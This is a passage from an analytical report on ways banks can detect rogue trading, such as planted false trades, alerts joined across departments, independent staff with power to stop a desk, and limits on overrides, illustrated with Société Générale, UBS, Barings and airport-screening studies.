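| 59 caught out of 60 | 7.7% |
| 300 caught out of 300 | 1.0% |

These limits apply only to frauds like the planted ones, so a trick that nobody thought to plant remains untested. If the 60 items include ten examples of each of six tricks, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for any one trick is probably below 26%.

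A bank could run thousands of such tests on a model before using it, and repeat them whenever the model's version or instructions changed. This is an advantage over testing people, who have other work to do.

### Reviewers who recognize the test

Planted items are much less useful if reviewers can tell they are planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged about 34% of such images unrealistic because the weapon looked wrongly placed or the scene was implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted weapons, but the researchers think such scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real ones.

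Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag. A bank should therefore hide its false trades in busy accounts and give them plausible amounts and histories. It should also include a plausible excuse, because staff who notice a discrepancy might still believe a trader's explanation.

The choice of tester matters too. *GAO's Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports, and screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports struggled to find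 testers the screeners didn't know. The gap narrowed after TSA warned local managers about it and continued the contractor's tests for six months.

These programs also need maintenance. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results from threat image projection. TSA attributed gaps in its data partly to staff turning the program off on new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with it. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary. UBS's missing futures report was a similar failure, and a planted futures trade might have exposed it.

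In a bank, internal auditors or an outside firm should plant the false trades and keep a sealed list of them. Otherwise a trader who entered a false trade could claim it was a test. The testers would also have to make sure that no planted trade led to a payment or distorted the accounts.

Planted items could have shown that Macquarie's daily comparison left out trades with future clearing dates, and that staff at Société Générale closed alerts on the trader's word. They would not have solved the problem at NAB or JPMorgan, where managers already had warnings.

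### Joining alerts across departments

No department at Société Générale saw more than a fraction of the alerts about Kerviel. A bank could add up all the alerts about each trader and send the total to a senior person when the number or the amount passes a threshold.

Sorting the inspectors' list of alerts by month gives an idea of when this would have worked.

| Month in 2007 | Alerts about Kerviel | Different controls involved |
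|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 3 |
| February | 4 | 3 |
| March | 1 | 1 |
| April | 6 | 5 |
| May | 8 | 5 |
| June | 7 | 5 |
| July | 10 | 8 |

A threshold of six alerts in a month would have identified him in April. His hidden futures position grew from €5.5 billion at the end of March to €28 billion at the end of June, so an investigation in April could have prevented most of that growth.

A threshold based on size would also have worked that month. Accounting staff reported movements of nearly €13 billion in each of six balance sheet accounts linked to his main trading account. Each movement was about 100 times his desk's net position limit.

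A good threshold is easy to pick after the fact. Société Générale's equities division had 385 people in arbitrage and volatility trading. If each honest trader averaged two unrelated alerts a month, about six of them would reach the threshold of six alerts in any month. The number would probably be higher in practice, because one booking problem can set off several controls.

The inspectors' search for similar frauds gives a better idea of the work involved. To clear the 315 people they had picked out, they interviewed traders, managers and support staff and checked the trades in question. That effort made sense after a loss of €4.9 billion, but a bank could hardly repeat it every month. It would have to rank the traders and investigate only the few with the most or largest unexplained alerts.

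Joined alerts would probably have exposed Klein, who was responsible for most of his desk's canceled, amended and backdated trades. They might have exposed Adoboli before August 11, 2011, because by then managers knew about four limit breaches and Operations had found late and unmatched futures trades. They would have been less useful at Allfirst, where an employee skipped the confirmations that should have produced the alerts.

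### Someone outside the business who can stop it

Even a good warning helps only if someone can act on it. A bank could give a named person outside the trading business the power to freeze a desk's new trades, withhold approval or order the desk to reduce its positions. That person should report to the board's risk committee, and their pay and promotion should not depend on the desk.

Someone with the authority to intervene would have helped most at NAB and JPMorgan. Such a person could also have saved Barings by removing Leeson from the back office after the 1994 audit. They would have helped less at Société Générale or Macquarie until somebody had brought them convincing evidence.

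Besides being independent, a person with the power to stop a desk must receive the evidence and understand it. UBS's internal auditors reported directly to the chairman of the board and to its risk committee, yet they did not have to pass on their 2010 findings about missing supervisory reports. The JPMorgan risk manager who dismissed an accurate loss estimate would not have judged it better from another department.

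The ambitions of some UBS middle office staff suggest that career incentives matter as well as pay. When Société Générale's inspectors searched for similar frauds, they treated it as a warning sign if someone who knew the bank's controls well had moved to the front office. A bank could bar control staff from joining a desk they had recently checked, though this would make control jobs less attractive to ambitious employees.

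The experiments on bribery and shared profits described earlier give some support to separating a reviewer's pay from the deal, but they did not test this redesign in a bank. Its main drawback is that a cautious outside reviewer will sometimes stop good business. The reviewer would also need to see only the largest or most persistent alerts, since 50 needless alerts a day would leave no time to investigate a serious one.

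### Delays and overrides

Traders will object that waiting for evidence costs money, and sometimes they will be right. A bank that fails to meet a margin call on time may default, so its staff can't hold the payment for days while they investigate. But they can pay what the exchange requires, freeze new trades on the account and demand an explanation the same afternoon.

In many other cases, the harm from waiting depends on what the bank assumes in the meantime. If UBS had counted each loss that Adoboli blamed on an error as real until he proved the error, $1.6 billion of losses would have appeared in its reports in August 2011. Adoboli would have had a reason to supply the proof quickly. By that August, though, he had lost most of the money.

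Applying the same principle to positions would have worked earlier. If Société Générale had refused to count a trade as a hedge until the counterparty confirmed it, Kerviel's desk would have broken its limit almost as soon as he began making large bets. The rule would also put honest traders over their limits while they waited for confirmations, so a bank would need to allow short delays for ordinary amounts.

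Managers and traders can still override a hard limit, as they did at JPMorgan and Citigroup. The best protection is to make every override temporary, require approval from outside the business, and count each override as another alert about the desk. These measures make overrides harder to hide, but someone still has to refuse the bad ones.

### Comparing the six

| Redesign | Evidence | Main cost | Would probably have helped at | Would probably have missed |
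|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured, at least in part** | | | | |
| Reviewer records a judgment first | Medical experiments, with mixed results | A full human review | UBS, perhaps | Frauds backed by forged documents |
| Model may hold but not release | Airport experiments on alarms that screeners can't clear | No savings on reviewers, and more false alarms | Barings, Macquarie | NAB |
| Planted items | Airport data and laboratory experiments, with mixed results | Upkeep, secrecy and more false alarms | Société Générale, UBS, Macquarie | NAB, JPMorgan |
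| **Argued mainly from past losses** | | | | |
| Evidence the preparer can't influence | Investigations of frauds | Slow replies and extra calls | Société Générale, UBS, Barings, Allfirst, Macquarie | JPMorgan |
| Joined alerts | Alerts listed after the fraud | Investigations of innocent traders | Société Générale, Macquarie, perhaps UBS | Allfirst, JPMorgan |
| Outside person who can stop the desk | Investigations, and related bribery experiments | Good business stopped by mistake | Barings, NAB, JPMorgan | Société Générale and Macquarie, until evidence arrived |

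The redesigns with the best measurements differ from those that would have stopped the most losses. Requiring outside evidence might have helped in five of these cases, but the support for it comes from reconstructions of those cases. The measured results come from studies of physicians, airport screeners and volunteers searching for letters, not of staff checking trades.

A bank could fill part of this gap itself by requiring outside evidence in some departments, leaving the old procedure in others, and planting the same false trades in both. A few dozen planted trades would be enough to reveal a difference in catch rates as large as the one between the two invented reviewers.
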